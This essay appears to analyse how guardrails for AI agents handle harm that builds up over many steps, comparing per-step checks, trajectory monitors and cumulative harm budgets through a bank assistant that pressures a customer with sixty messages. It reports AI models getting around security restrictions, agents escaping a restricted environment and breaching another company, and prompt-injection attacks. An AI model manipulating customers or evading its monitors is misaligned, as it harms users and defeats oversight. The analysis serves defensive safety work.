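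Mathematically, harm at step $t$ can depend on everything observed so far, not just the effects of a single action. For example, an operator could define harm as "the customer has by now come under too much pressure". The guardrail would then evaluate the trajectory so far, but someone would still have to specify how much pressure is too much. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses separate thresholds for releasing one answer and for the harm that a deployed system may cause overall.

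### Small risks over a long run

If each step has an independent probability $p$ of causing harm, the probability of at least one harm in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The result does not require full independence. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) derives a lower bound of this form, assuming that if no violation has occurred yet, the chance of one at each new opportunity never falls below some fixed level. As the opportunities continue, a violation becomes almost certain. The bound counts only steps where a violation is possible, which strengthens the case for step checks. If only 20 of the 1,000 steps could cause harm, the figure falls from 63% to about 2%.

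Harms at different steps may also have a common cause. If a checker has one blind spot, it might miss every harmful action in the runs where that blind spot matters and none in the others. The chance of harm somewhere in a run could then be as low as 0.1%. At the other extreme, if no run contains more than one harm, the chances add up to 100% over 1,000 steps. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) places its measure of a run's risk between the same two limits, the largest single-step risk and the sum of the risks at every step.

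An operator who doesn't know how the harms are related can use the upper limit, which holds in every case. It is called the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality:

$$P(\text{harm at some step}) \;\le\; p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n.$$

Keeping the risk at each step at or below 0.001% is enough to keep the total risk over 1,000 steps at or below 1%. Assuming the steps are independent raises the per-step limit only slightly, to about 0.001005%.

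| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one harm at 0.1% per step, if independent | Allowance per step for a total of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.0001% |

An allowance of 0.001% is hard to meet and to verify. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 steps and the checker stops 95% of those actions. The remaining risk is 0.005% per step, five times the allowance. A tester would have to observe about 300,000 independent steps without any harm to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.001%.

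The operator must also know how long the run will be, or cap it. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring AI risk over time, gives its joint guarantee for a fixed number of future periods, and requires the permitted failure rates for those periods to add up to no more than the total permitted rate. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the union bound to successive blocks of steps, and obtains a limit on total risk that grows in proportion to time. Shrinking the allowance at each step can avoid fixing the length in advance. For example, an allowance of $1\%/(t(t+1))$ at step $t$ adds up to less than 1% however long the run lasts. But the allowance falls from 0.5% at the first step to about one in a hundred million at step 1,000, which lets the agent do almost nothing and so in effect caps the run.

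The allowances need not be equal. Engineers who plan the movements of vehicles and other machines use a method called *risk allocation*, which *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits to Ono and Williams. The planner divides the permitted risk among the constraints, choosing the shares that allow the best plan. An operator could similarly give a payment a larger share than a calendar lookup. This makes better use of the 1%, but a run with many risky steps still has to divide the same 1% among them.

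These calculations concern the chance that some step is harmful, so they have little bearing on the savings customer's case. Even a checker that stopped every harmful message would have let the agent wear her down.

### Sharp conditions stricter than the vague one

Defenders of step checks can handle vague words such as "manipulative" with the method used in the proof by invariant, which is to enforce a precise condition stricter than the vague one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests one way to find such a condition when people disagree about what a policy means. Its proposed guardrail estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of the policy. If one reading of "manipulative" prohibits artificial deadlines and another prohibits repeated reminders, the agent must avoid both. Each added reading can make the combined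 rule stricter but never looser.

Whether this catches harm by addition depends on what the condition measures. Suppose the condition is again a total pressure score of at most 0.30. For a run of up to sixty messages, a checker that looks at each message alone can guarantee this by lowering its limit per message from 0.05 to $0.30/60 = 0.005$. But every message in the example scores 0.02, so the checker would block even the first polite reminder. As with the union bound, protecting a long run this way makes each step's allowance very small. Checking the running total would be less strict, but it would mean checking the conversation so far rather than each message alone.

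The customer had already turned the product down, so a rule against promoting products a customer has refused would work better here. It needs only a record of the refusal, not a score, and it would stop the campaign at its first message. But it would also stop the bank from telling her that the product's terms had improved, and it works only because someone thought of refusals in advance. If she had never answered, the rule would allow all sixty messages.

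Sharp conditions can also catch combination and drift if they describe the right thing. The ban on sending email after reading a confidential file catches the leak of customer data, whereas a lower pass mark for single actions would not. In the insurance case, a rule could require every summary to keep all five facts that bear on the decision. The first summary would then fail because it leaves out the unverified sprinkler certificate. The checker can safely compare each summary with the previous one under this rule, because if no step loses a fact, the last summary still has all five. A rule that only required each summary to be nearly the same as the previous one would let small losses add up.

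Rules like these require the checker to know the relevant state, such as which products the customer has refused or which files the agent has read. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), which tests agents in business settings, found that a checker could read every earlier action and still miss risks that depended on the state those actions had produced. To catch those risks, checkers had to reconstruct that state and reason about it.

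### Anchored checks

When no one can write an exact rule, the checker can allow small changes, measured from a fixed point such as the original file. With a tolerance of 0.10, for example, this anchored check rejects the last insurance summary before the underwriter sees it, because the summary differs from the original by 0.19.

An anchored check can also catch harm that adds up, if the state it examines keeps the total. If the purchasing agent starts the day with $1,000 in its account, a third $90 purchase would leave $730. The balance would then have fallen by $270 since the morning, which is over the $250 limit, so the checker can refuse the purchase. In the savings case, the pressure on the customer builds up without changing anything the checker can measure. Her account looks the same as it did at the start until she moves her money.

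Combination is harder for an anchored check to catch because the state may look normal until the last step. Reading a confidential file leaves the file unchanged. The state differs from the starting state only when customer data leaves the company, so the checker has to predict the result of the email before allowing it. It must also include the location of customer data in the comparison.

Choosing an anchor is difficult, as researchers have found when trying to penalise agents for side effects. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, notes that comparing with the starting state needs no extra computation but penalises the agent for every change that would have happened anyway. If the savings customer had decided to move her money before the first message arrived, an anchored check would still count the move against the agent. The alternative is to compare with what would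 have happened if the agent had done nothing, but this requires a simulation, and a bank customer who receives no messages is much harder to simulate than a simple game. It may also give an agent a reason to undo its own good work, because the benefits also count as changes from the world in which it did nothing.

One could instead ask at each step what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that the agent is then not penalized for side effects that inaction would also have caused. For example, if an agent driving on a winding road would crash by doing nothing, it is not penalized for damage that the crash would have caused anyway. For the savings customer, the starting point for the comparison moves forward with every message. By message 60 she is already worn down, and she would be almost as worn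 down if the agent stayed silent.

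## The case for judging the whole trajectory

Suppose the bank sends the same sixty messages to sixty different customers, one each, instead of sending them all to the retired customer. At worst, a few people are mildly annoyed. A checker that reads each message alone gives the same sixty verdicts in both cases, so no pass mark could allow the harmless mailing and stop the harmful one.

The best argument for judging trajectories seems to be that some harms are patterns that no single step contains. We could delete any one of the sixty messages and the conversation would still be manipulative, so it makes little sense to ask which message was the manipulative one. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman similarly think we can assess long projects only over the whole period they take up.

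Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, make the same case for ordinary business rules, and point out that sometimes even one agent's whole trajectory is too little to go on. In one of their examples, a financial firm keeps its advisory side and its trading side apart. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose answer may contain information that nobody should hold alongside the deal data. Neither agent broke a rule on its own, so a verifier would need both trajectories. (The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.)

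### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

OpenAI came to a similar view through experience, as it explained in its July 2026 report on long-running models. During limited internal use, one such model got around security restrictions through steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI's controls checked each action separately, blocking what was not allowed and asking the user to approve what was sensitive. The company concluded that such controls cannot track the overall goal of a run lasting hours or weeks, and that a persistent model can learn what an approval system misses. It now wants safeguards to address a further question: "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

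OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, as it develops, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and can resume the session if the alarm was false.

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal deployments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It did not report detection rates or a false-alarm rate. OpenAI notes that a replayed model does not always misbehave in the same way. The company had also changed the model's training and given users more control, and it does not say which of these changes the replay included. The test is encouraging, but it does not show how much reading the whole trajectory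 helps.

One of the misses was a single command that, had it not timed out, would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. A step check should catch a command like that, which is a good reason to use a trajectory monitor alongside step checks, not instead of them.

By November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) appeared, the company was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. It treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection, partly because monitoring depends on how much a model reveals. Cheating is easier to catch when the model's reasoning includes the intent to cheat. That presumably matters more for a trajectory monitor than for a step check, since the trajectory monitor has to work out what the steps are for.

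### What a monitor can enforce during a run

Whether a prefix is enough to go on depends on the policy. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, distinguish two kinds. A *safety property* requires that some "bad thing" never happens. If a run violates it, some prefix of the run is already beyond repair. Write $\sigma$ for a run, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ steps and $\beta$ for a continuation:

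$$\sigma \text{ violates } P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } i, \text{ for every } \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \text{ violates } P.$$

The purchasing agent's $250 daily limit is a safety property. Once the agent has spent $270 in a day, no later action can undo the violation.

A *liveness property* requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Every prefix $\alpha$, however bad it looks, still has a continuation that satisfies the property:

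$$\text{for every } \alpha, \text{ for some } \beta:\; \alpha\beta \text{ satisfies } P.$$

The rule that the agent eventually answers every complaint is a liveness property. An answer could still come however long a complaint has waited, so no finite part of a run can prove a violation. Adding a deadline would turn the rule into a safety property. Alpern and Schneider prove that any rule about single runs can be split into a safety property and a liveness property, and a run follows the rule exactly when it satisfies both.

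In these terms, Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties. The run might end at any moment, so the monitor has to halt it if the steps so far are unacceptable, even if a later step would have fixed the problem. Suppose an agent may make temporary copies of a customer file as long as none remain when the run ends. Halting the agent while a copy exists would cause the violation that the monitor is meant to prevent. A monitor that can also take actions could delete the copy before halting the run, and such monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

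A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce every safety property. If an agent must answer within 24 hours, the monitor can detect a violation as soon as the time runs out, but halting the agent can't prevent it because time keeps passing. Schneider points out that a limit on the number of steps avoids this problem, because the monitor can stop the agent from taking more.

Other policies concern sets of possible runs rather than single runs. Schneider's example is information flow, where whether one value leaks into another depends partly on what the second value would have been in other possible runs. Some manipulation may be like this. Whether the bank's assistant exploited the customer's tiredness depends partly on what it would have written to someone who was not tired, and no monitor can determine that from one conversation.

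### A monitor with two states

A halting monitor can enforce a rule against sending anything after reading confidential data. The rule is a form of history-based access control, which Basin et al. (2012) count among the policies such a monitor can enforce. Schneider's machine has two states, called *clear* and *exposed* here, and the run starts in *clear*.

| Present state | Agent reads confidential data | Agent sends a message | Agent does anything else |
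|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Allow, move to exposed | Allow, stay clear | Allow, stay clear |
| Exposed | Allow, stay exposed | Halt | Allow, stay exposed |

Suppose an agent emails a colleague, opens a public price list, reads the customer database, writes a summary and emails the colleague again. The monitor stays in *clear* for the first two steps, moves to *exposed* at the third, allows the fourth and halts the run before the second email. The two emails could be identical, but the monitor treats them differently because the agent read the customer database in between. According to Kaptein and colleagues, most business policies need about as little memory as this one: the most sensitive data touched so far, whether a person has given approval, or the number of steps.

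Connecting the table to a real system is the hard part. Schneider warns that "send" has to cover every way of sending a message, including those deep inside the system. An agent that can write code might create a new one, such as a small program that bypasses the official email tool.

The rule also blocks harmless emails, so an operator might add an exception for human approval. Kaptein and colleagues give such a policy for high-risk agents. It blocks an external action unless an approval appears earlier in the run. Read literally, the policy would let one approval in the morning cover every email for the rest of the day, including emails about files the agent had not opened when the person approved. It would be safer if each approval returned the monitor to *clear* and the next confidential read moved it back to *exposed*.

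### Step checks that use the full history

The two-state monitor blocks a single step just before it happens, but it also checks the trajectory, as Kaptein and colleagues' notation shows. They write a policy as a function $\pi(P_i, s^*)$ that gives the probability that the agent's proposed action, $s^*$, breaks the policy, given the run so far, $P_i$. (The full version also takes in the agent's identity and a record shared between agents.) If the function ignores $P_i$ and the content of the action, it is ordinary access control, a list of the types of action that this agent may take. If it uses all of $P_i$, it is judging the prefix made up of $P_i$ followed by $s^*$, so a step check with the full history is a trajectory-level check on prefixes. It lacks only the result of the proposed action, which is not yet known.

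But a checker can have the full history and still use it too narrowly. One of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has touched, and scores every other action as 0. They score a whole task by its last step. If an agent gets an email full of customer data past the checker and then closes the ticket, the task scores 0. A monitor for patterns has to assess the run as a whole as well as the next action.

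*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes ReDiR, a system that uses evidence from the whole trajectory to control each step. Before the agent proposes an action, its own model, fitted with a small trained adapter, compresses the entire prefix into eight vectors. The model then generates the action from the prefix and these vectors together. If the requests so far add up to something harmful, the vectors should steer the model towards ending the task.

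To train the adapter, the researchers split harmful tasks into innocent-looking requests spread over several turns. They also gave the same model each task in one piece, so that its purpose was obvious, and kept the answers in which the model safely ended the task. The adapter then learned to make the model respond the same way to the split version.

Attacks on three undefended models succeeded 59%, 41% and 63% of the time on 295 harmful tasks involving kinds of tools absent from training. With ReDiR, these rates were 6.1%, 0% and 6.8%. ReDiR also caused no unnecessary refusals on 50 harmless tasks, although with so few tasks the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Attacks that hide instructions in tool results were harder to stop, and on one model their success rate fell only from 20.7% to 13.1%. Dai and colleagues also tried padding the history with up to eight harmless requests. The overall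 success rate stayed between 6.7% and 10%, but the number of successful attacks on the ten file-system tasks rose from zero to two or three.

All the split tasks are cases of harm by combination. By the last request, anyone who reads the whole conversation can see the harmful purpose. The training prefixes all end at that request, and Dai and colleagues discarded those in which the harm had already happened, because controlling the next action could no longer prevent it. The savings conversation has no final request that completes a plan, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that ReDiR would detect slow pressure. ReDiR also gives no written verdict, since its eight vectors never appear as text. A manager who asks why the agent stopped has only the agent's own explanation.

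### One more message

The main objection to trajectory-level checks is that the paradox of the heap applies to them too. A judge that passed the last prefix can pass the next one because it adds only one mild message, and so on up to message 60. Reading the whole conversation even makes the tolerance principle look more plausible, because each new message is a smaller share of what the judge reads, falling from half at message 2 to less than 2% at message 60.

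The objection also limits how much the results about safety properties help here. Alpern and Schneider point out that their definition requires the bad thing to be discrete, with an identifiable point at which it happens. "The agent never becomes manipulative" meets this requirement only if some prefix is the first manipulative one. Classical logic implies that such a prefix exists, but a monitor would have to recognise it. Schneider's theorem is therefore useful only after somebody has decided where manipulation begins.

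Builders of trajectory judges often assume the line exists. Zheng and colleagues, for example, prompt the judge to name the "first or primary" unsafe step in an unsafe trajectory. In the savings conversation, the judge would have to choose a message arbitrarily. *StepSafe* highlights a more useful point, the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. If the harm in the savings case is the transfer, this point is exact, because the operator can prevent the transfer until the customer moves her money. But nobody knows in advance which message will be the last before she moves it, and by then she has already borne most of the pressure.

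However, a judge can ignore its previous verdict and read each prefix afresh. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tests detectors in roughly this way, revealing a trajectory one unit at a time and scoring every prefix. In one example, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant. The dashboard shows headaches and muscle twitching, and the agent changes three settings without asking anyone. Those changes are a definite event for the judge to find. The savings conversation has no such event, so the judge might stop the agent at one message on a first reading and at a different one on a second.

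Each new verdict is also another chance for a false alarm. If a judge checks a conversation after every message and wrongly objects to 1% of acceptable prefixes, and its errors are independent, it will stop about 45% of acceptable sixty-message conversations. Errors on nearly identical texts are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still tend to grow with the number of verdicts.

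### Fixed review points

An operator could instead have the judge read the conversation after every tenth message. The judge would then give six verdicts instead of sixty and read 210 messages instead of 1,830, counting rereadings. This also weakens the paradox, because few people would insist that ten more reminders can never matter. The judge could pass the conversation at message 20, hesitate at 30 and stop it at 40 without being inconsistent. If the bank manager asks why the agent stopped at 40 and not at 39, the operator can truthfully answer that no review was due at 39.

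The interval of ten is arbitrary, but this isn't a problem because the schedule doesn't depend on every tenth message being special. The reviewer still has to decide what to say at message 30. The schedule also leaves nine steps unchecked between reviews. That may not matter much for mild messages, but it could for payments, so the operator still needs step checks for irreversible actions.

OpenAI uses fixed review points for its most advanced training runs and for its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an AI reviewer examines the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. The reviewer looks at recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. A second agent can investigate by reconstructing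 the longer sequence of events, but only after the reviewer flags something. The reviewer could therefore miss a slow pattern that looks mild in each recent stretch, just as a check of single steps can miss a mild message.

### Comparing distant prefixes

The tolerance principle is persuasive only for prefixes of nearly the same length. Suppose the customer is still asking questions about the product after ten messages, but after sixty she has asked nothing for weeks and just keeps saying no. Anyone who reads the two prefixes side by side can see the difference. A monitor could routinely compare each prefix with the one fifty messages earlier. An anchored check on her account would find no change until she moved her money, but comparing the conversations could show the pressure building up before then.

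A big difference is not necessarily bad, though, since a mortgage application also looks very different after sixty messages than after ten. The judge therefore needs a narrower question, such as whether the customer is now under much more pressure than before. "Much more" is also vague, and we can rebuild the paradox with pairs of prefixes. The difference between messages 9 and 59 is almost the same as between messages 10 and 60, so if the first is tolerable, the second seems tolerable too. The comparison still gives the operator strong evidence that the conversation went wrong somewhere in between, and a reason to doubt any chain of small approvals that ended in a pass, but it doesn't show where to stop the agent.

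### Explicit patterns

An operator who needs an exact stopping point can replace the vague word with a pattern that software can recognise. For example, a rule could let an agent approach a customer at most twice about a product after she has refused it. This rule is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it with one small counter for each product. It would stop the savings campaign before the third message but, unlike a complete ban on mentioning refused products, would let the bank tell the customer that the terms had improved. Harassment laws do something similar when they require a course of conduct.

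The paradox does not undermine this rule, because the operator only has to believe that a third approach is a good place to stop, not that manipulation begins there.

Such rules are easy to get around, though. The agent could send sixty messages by approaching the customer twice about each of thirty products. The rule can also misfire, for instance when a customer who once refused a product later asks for several reminders about it. The operator can add more patterns and have a judge look for anything they miss, but the judge then faces the tolerance problem again.

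How much the patterns leave out depends on the kind of work. Kaptein and colleagues expect most of the policies that organisations care about to be simple threshold rules on the run so far, although they give no count. That is plausible for payments, approvals and access to data, but much less so for conversations with customers, where the worry is often manipulation itself.

### Verdicts that come too late

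A judge that waits for the run to finish has an easier task, because it has all the evidence and gives one verdict. It doesn't have to identify the message where the conversation became manipulative. But by the time the bank learns that its assistant wore the customer down, she has already moved her money. Kaptein and colleagues note that a check after execution is sometimes all an operator can get, for example when an outside supplier shares its agent's logs but offers no way to interrupt the agent. Such a check is most useful when someone can undo the harm, as the bank may be able to do by reversing the transfer. It is less useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

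Judging prefixes during the run shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. After OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems, OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring on a simulation of the incident. The alert came about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In a real incident in September, the monitoring flagged a breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that after a decision to intervene, OpenAI's system for shutting down research jobs can take up to another 35 seconds to cut off a model's output. All these figures come from OpenAI, which already understood the incident it simulated. Monitoring with these delays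 is fast enough for an attack that takes 30 hours, but too slow to stop a payment that an agent is about to make.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor uses past runs to estimate how likely the present run is to reach a violation within the next few steps, and it intervenes if the probability is too high. This suits leaks, where reading a sensitive file is an early warning of a dangerous email. Slow pressure on a customer gives fewer early signs, because a pattern has to repeat before anyone can recognise it. If the operator needs forty messages to be sure that the assistant is wearing the customer down, the customer will already have received them all. Stopping at message 15 would spare her most of them, but on evidence that weak the operator would also cut off some conversations that would have stayed acceptable.

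## The case for a cumulative harm budget

A budget spares the operator the wait for clear evidence, because the operator decides before the first message how much pressure the customer may receive in total. Write $c_t$ for the harm cost of step $t$ and $B$ for the limit. The checker adds the cost of the proposed step to the costs of the steps it has already allowed, and allows the new step only if

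$$c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_t \le B.$$

Each message in the savings case adds 0.02 to the harm total. With a limit of 0.50, the checker allows 25 messages and refuses the 26th, which would bring the total to 0.52.

The limit stays at 0.50 however long the run lasts, so the operator doesn't have to know the length in advance or give every step a tiny allowance. Steps assigned no harm use none of the budget, so if only ten steps in a run of 1,000 are doubtful, the whole 0.50 is available for those ten.

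The budget blocks the sorites argument because "the total is at most 0.50" is an invariant that holds by arithmetic and doesn't depend on the word "manipulative". A total of 0.52 clearly exceeds the limit, even though one more mild message may not seem enough to make a conversation manipulative. The total also gives the bank manager a reason for the stop at message 26.

A budget doesn't remove the vagueness, though. The operator still has to choose a limit, and 0.48 would have been as reasonable as 0.50. The operator also has to score each message, and a score of 0.03 for each would stop the agent after 16 messages.

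### Limits on the average

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding good outcomes, have studied harm budgets for decades. They usually start from a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action, plus chance. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost to each action. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, credit the standard version to Altman (1999). With $\pi$ for the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the problem is

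$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le B.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the runs the policy might produce, so the constraint limits only the average, and single runs can go far above it. Suppose the assistant leaves nine customers in ten alone and sends every tenth customer 250 messages. The total for each customer it messages is 5.00, ten times the limit, but the average is exactly 0.50, so the policy satisfies the constraint. If wearing people down leads to sales, training might well produce a policy like this.

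*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves that the best policy under a limit on the average can exceed a limit on single runs by any amount. Tightening the limit on the average until every run complies can produce a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best one that respects the limit in every run. Another option is to limit the average over the worst runs, say the worst 5%, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. This would rule out the policy above, but one customer in a thousand could still receive 1,250 messages.

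Sootla and colleagues instead make the remaining budget part of the state. Leaving out their discounting of later costs, the remaining budget $z$ follows

$$z_0 = B, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t,$$

and the agent incurs an infinite penalty if $z$ ever falls below zero. The limit then holds in every run, except perhaps in a set of runs with total probability zero. (In practice they train with a large finite penalty, so a trained agent only approximates this.) *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) pictures the same idea as a stack of copies of the world, one for each unit of damage the agent can still afford. Every unsafe event moves the agent down one level, and on the bottom level the next one means failure.

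An agent that knows its remaining budget can plan how to use it. With 0.04 left, the bank's assistant could save its last two messages for a real change in the product's terms. McMahan and Zhu show that a policy with no record of past costs must either be too cautious or risk breaking the limit. The total so far is all the agent needs to remember about past costs.

However, planning well within a hard budget is difficult. The planning problem includes the knapsack problem, in which we choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. McMahan and Zhu prove that planning is NP-complete even with one state and two actions, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Enforcing the limit is much easier, since the checker does one addition and one comparison per step. Later work has tried to combine enforcement with good planning. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward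 CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), one method blocks unsafe actions and still reaches the best achievable result, provided that the builder knows how actions affect safety.

### Privacy budgets

Privacy researchers have the most developed theory of how small costs add up. A database can protect the people in it by adding random noise to every answer. The method $M$ that produces the answers satisfies *differential privacy* with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person and any set $S$ of possible answers,

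$$P(M(D) \in S) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including one person's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. A looser version of the definition adds a small failure probability $\delta$ to the right-hand side.

Under *basic composition*, the parameters of successive queries add up, so a hundred queries at 0.1 each total 10. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, a guarantee at that level provides very little protection. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) defines the *privacy budget* as the largest parameter allowed for answering queries, and a database manager might set one for a particular period.

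*Advanced composition* gives a smaller total in exchange for an added failure probability $\delta'$. In the form that *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) uses, $k$ queries at $\varepsilon$ each cost at most

$$\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}\;\varepsilon \;+\; k\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

For a hundred queries at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta' = 0.00001$, the first term is about 4.80 and the second about 1.05, so the total is about 5.85 instead of 10. The total is smaller because, with the added noise, some answers raise an observer's suspicion about a person and others lower it, so the losses partly cancel. *From One Query to Many* (2026) notes that this formula is no help once the per-query $\varepsilon$ reaches $\ln 2$, about 0.69, because the second term alone is then at least as large as the basic total.

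These theorems assume that someone fixes the cost of every query in advance. An agent, by contrast, decides what to do next after seeing the last result. Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, extended the theory to costs chosen along the way. They define two tools:

- A *privacy filter* stops the queries before the total exceeds a budget set in advance.
- A *privacy odometer* reports the loss so far and needs no budget.

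Filters can match the earlier bounds up to constant factors. Odometers are sometimes slightly worse, because an odometer's reading must be valid whenever the analyst chooses to look, including when the loss happens to be high. *DDUO* (2021), a paper on a tool for tracking privacy, explains that with basic composition, choosing the privacy loss allowed at each step along the way makes no difference to the total. The harm budget in the savings case works like a filter with basic composition.

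Some researchers already apply privacy accounting to AI agents. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) fixes the total number of calls on private data in advance and counts every retry. In its example, an agent prepares four prompts with at most eight attempts each. Each attempt adds 0.025 to the privacy total, so those calls add at most 0.80. When the agent reaches the cap, it stops making calls on private data and fills the gaps with a public default. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) still calls accounting over a whole session an open problem.

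Formulas for adding up privacy loss can also fail within a single run. In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026), an agent adds noise to its offers to hide its owner's limits, but the noise shrinks to nothing as the deadline approaches, so the privacy loss per round grows without limit. The paper uses a version of advanced composition that assumes the same loss in every round. No rule for adding losses can keep the total bounded when the loss in a single round can be unlimited.

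### Budgets for AI agents

The clearest measurement of what limits on totals add comes from Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*. Their system limits quantities that software can count. Some limits come from the user's request, such as "at most three emails". Others are thresholds on the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something and the amount of text processed, which Du and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of earlier runs on similar tasks. They tested the system against attackers who hide instructions in the material that an agent reads, and switched on the controls one at a time:

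| Controls in force | Successful attacks, AgentDyn benchmark | Successful attacks, telecom part of DTap benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Plus thresholds on totals from past runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Limits on totals helped a lot on AgentDyn but only a little on the telecom tasks. The order of the rows affects the results, because each control could stop only the attacks that the earlier ones had missed. The last control also reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks the agent completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%.

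The thresholds in the last row are looser than strict budgets. When an agent reaches one, the system holds the action, asks the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. In the savings case, a threshold of 25 messages would rise to 37.5, then 56.25, then about 84, so an assistant that persisted through three interruptions could send all sixty messages. Small extensions of a limit are as easy to tolerate as small messages, so a budget keeps small steps from adding up to harm only if its limit stays fixed. RATION does keep the user's own limits fixed.

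Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use one shared budget for the whole run. Before each action, their system samples several possible results, scores the harm in each and compares a weighted average of the worst scores with the remaining budget. If the average exceeds the budget, the system rejects the action and tries another. It ends the run after about three failures. With GPT-5.2 as the agent's model, attacks that put instructions directly into the user's request succeeded 69.8% of the time without a defence and 48.4% with the full system. When Pan and colleagues replaced the worst scores with an ordinary average, the attack success rate rose to 77.75%, which supports the objection to limits on average harm.

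Removing the budget raised the figure to 81.25%. This is worse than an agent with no defence at all, and it is hard to see why. This version also seems to have had no limit, so the comparison shows that the system needs some limit, but not that the limit has to be cumulative. A version with a separate limit on each step would have been a better test.

In one simulation, adding a budget increased harm. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated runs of twenty actions in which a controller could let an action proceed, verify it, try it in an isolated copy of the system or ask a person. Without a budget, 7.02% of runs included a seriously harmful action. With a budget that sent actions for extra scrutiny once it was used up, 11.82% did, and the average total harm per run rose from 0.123 to 0.167. Both versions used the same amount of computation, but with the budget the controller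 used too much of it on low-risk actions late in the run. This is a good argument against using a budget to decide which actions get extra scrutiny. It is weaker evidence about a budget that ends the run, which *CASEL* did not test.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents that work for one company. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate a total exposure of $250,000. When a supplier's price jumps, all the agents try to buy at once. Limits on individual agents blocked no purchases in 300 runs, and total exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept exposure within the company's limit in every run. Halting the agents once observed losses reached that limit worked less well, and when losses were observed late, exposure reached 2.2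 times the limit. The shared budget allowed all the routine purchases before the price jump but only 14% of those in the rush that followed, and then left little for ordinary business until the next period.

### Why harm is harder to add than privacy loss

Composition theorems for privacy prove that the charges for single queries, added in the right way, are an upper bound on the loss from all of them together. A corresponding theorem for harm would say that

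$$H(a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n) \;\le\; c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n,$$

where $H$ is the harm that the actions do together. No theorem says this for harm in general, and it is false for the agent that reads a confidential file and then emails it. It does hold for money spent. It may also hold for three reminders in one hour if the customer barely notices the third, in which case the sum is too high and the checker just stops early. But if each message weighs more on a customer who is already tired, the sum is too low. Advanced composition has no obvious counterpart here either, because sixty sales messages all push in the same direction and nothing cancels.

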